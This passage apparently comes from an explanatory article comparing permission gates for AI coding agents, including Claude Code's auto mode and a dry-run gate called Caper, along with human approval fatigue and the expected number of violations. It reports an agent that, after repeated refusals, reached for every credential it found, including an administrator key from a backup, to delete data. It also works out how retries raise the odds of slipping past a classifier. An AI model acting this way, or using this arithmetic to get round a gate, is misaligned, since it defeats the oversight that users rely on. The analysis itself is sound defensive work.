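| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
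| Caper's model without the record of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The gate in the fourth row makes up for missing information by being strict. It prevents much of the harm but also blocks most of the harmless twins. When the model was asked to predict the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell further, to 3.9 percent, but the gate still blocked 61.8 percent of the twins. Only the observed effects separated the harmful cases from their harmless twins. The auto mode figure comes from a set-up that used another company's model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure Anthropic's own product exactly.

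On a second benchmark of 682 tasks, where the harm was often easier to recognise, the differences were smaller. Harm occurred in 19.7 percent of tasks with no gate, 14.8 percent with auto mode and 6.7 percent with Caper. Each system ran each task once, and the researchers had built the set of twins themselves. Caper's model took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, compared with 174 milliseconds or less for the fixed rules above. The trial run added about half a second to each approved command.

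This method suits work inside a computer that the gate controls. It can't rehearse the mixer refund, because the payment service would have to move real money to show what happens. The tests also did not include programs that detect a trial run and behave well until it is over.

### What people do with the same prompts

Auto mode replaces a system in which the user approved each action. Users approve 93 percent of permission prompts according to one Anthropic account and 97 percent according to the other. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since a perfectly attentive user would approve 97 percent of prompts if 97 percent were harmless. How well users perform as a gate depends on how many dangerous actions they catch.

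Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers to work with a coding agent. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of them. Fatigue seems to have played a part, since testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

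The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Adding a person who clicks through every prompt would therefore have reduced the misses to 110.

This evidence is limited because the testers were working in an artificial environment, where a deleted database would have had no consequences for them, and people may be more careful with their own projects. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which favours the classifier because it performs worse on ambiguous requests. Finally, Anthropic paid for the study and wanted to make auto mode the default.

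Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. And because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, auto mode's rate of serious harm would look lower if its sessions were flagged more often for trivial reasons, even if the gate prevented no harm.

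People do seem to pay attention when they are asked to approve a plan. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. Plans come up less often and are easier to judge than shell commands, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The testers' results suggest that such a review works only if prompts are rare enough for the reviewer to read them.

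### Expected violations in 10,000 actions

A miss rate alone doesn't tell the finance manager how many bad actions to expect, because that also depends on how many the agent proposes. Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, m the miss rate and f the rate of wrongful refusals. Among N actions that reach the gate, the expected numbers are

violations that pass = N × b × m

good actions blocked = N × (1 − b) × f

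Anthropic's published rates are 17 percent for m and 0.4 percent for f. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, then 10,000 proposals include 10 bad ones, and the gate passes 1.7 of those on average. It also blocks about 40 good actions. The other rows of the table show how these numbers change with the assumed share of bad proposals.

| Assumed share of bad proposals | Bad proposals in 10,000 | Violations that pass | Good actions blocked | Share of blocks that stop a bad action |
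|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

In the first two rows, most blocks are mistakes, even though the gate wrongly blocks only one good action in 250. A user who sees this may start to override the gate without checking. At the 70.3 percent miss rate from the ambiguous requests, the middle row would have 7 violations instead of 1.7. A bad action that never reaches the classifier, such as an edit to a file that controls a live system, adds one full violation, compared with an average of 0.17 for one that does.

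The assumed share of bad calls is the least certain number in the calculation. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) offers a rough estimate from tests with coding agents. A gate refused requests in 5 of 90 steps, where each step was a piece of work rather than a single tool call. If every step took 50 calls and each of those five steps contained one bad call, about one call in 900 would be bad. Both assumptions are guesses, and the tests included planted temptations that ordinary work may lack.

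In one of the five steps, the gate refused the agent seven times. The agent was trying to clear a lock on a calendar by deleting data, and it tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's key from a backup file. That gate applied a fixed rule, so the seventh attempt had no better chance than the first. Repeated attempts are more likely to get past a gate that makes random errors. If each attempt had an independent 17 percent chance of passing, an agent would get a bad action through 43 percent of the time before its third refusal in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, since a classifier that has refused a command will probably refuse a similar one. But an agent that keeps looking for another way can commit more violations than the table suggests.

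In the shop, a fixed rule can enforce the $200 limit, so the classifier only has to judge whether claims are genuine. If one claim in 1,000 is false and the classifier misses 17 percent of those, the shop would lose at most $340 to false claims for every 10,000 claims it handles, and 40 honest customers would have to try again. No one has measured how often a classifier misses false claims about broken mixers, so the manager would have to measure this on the claims her shop receives.
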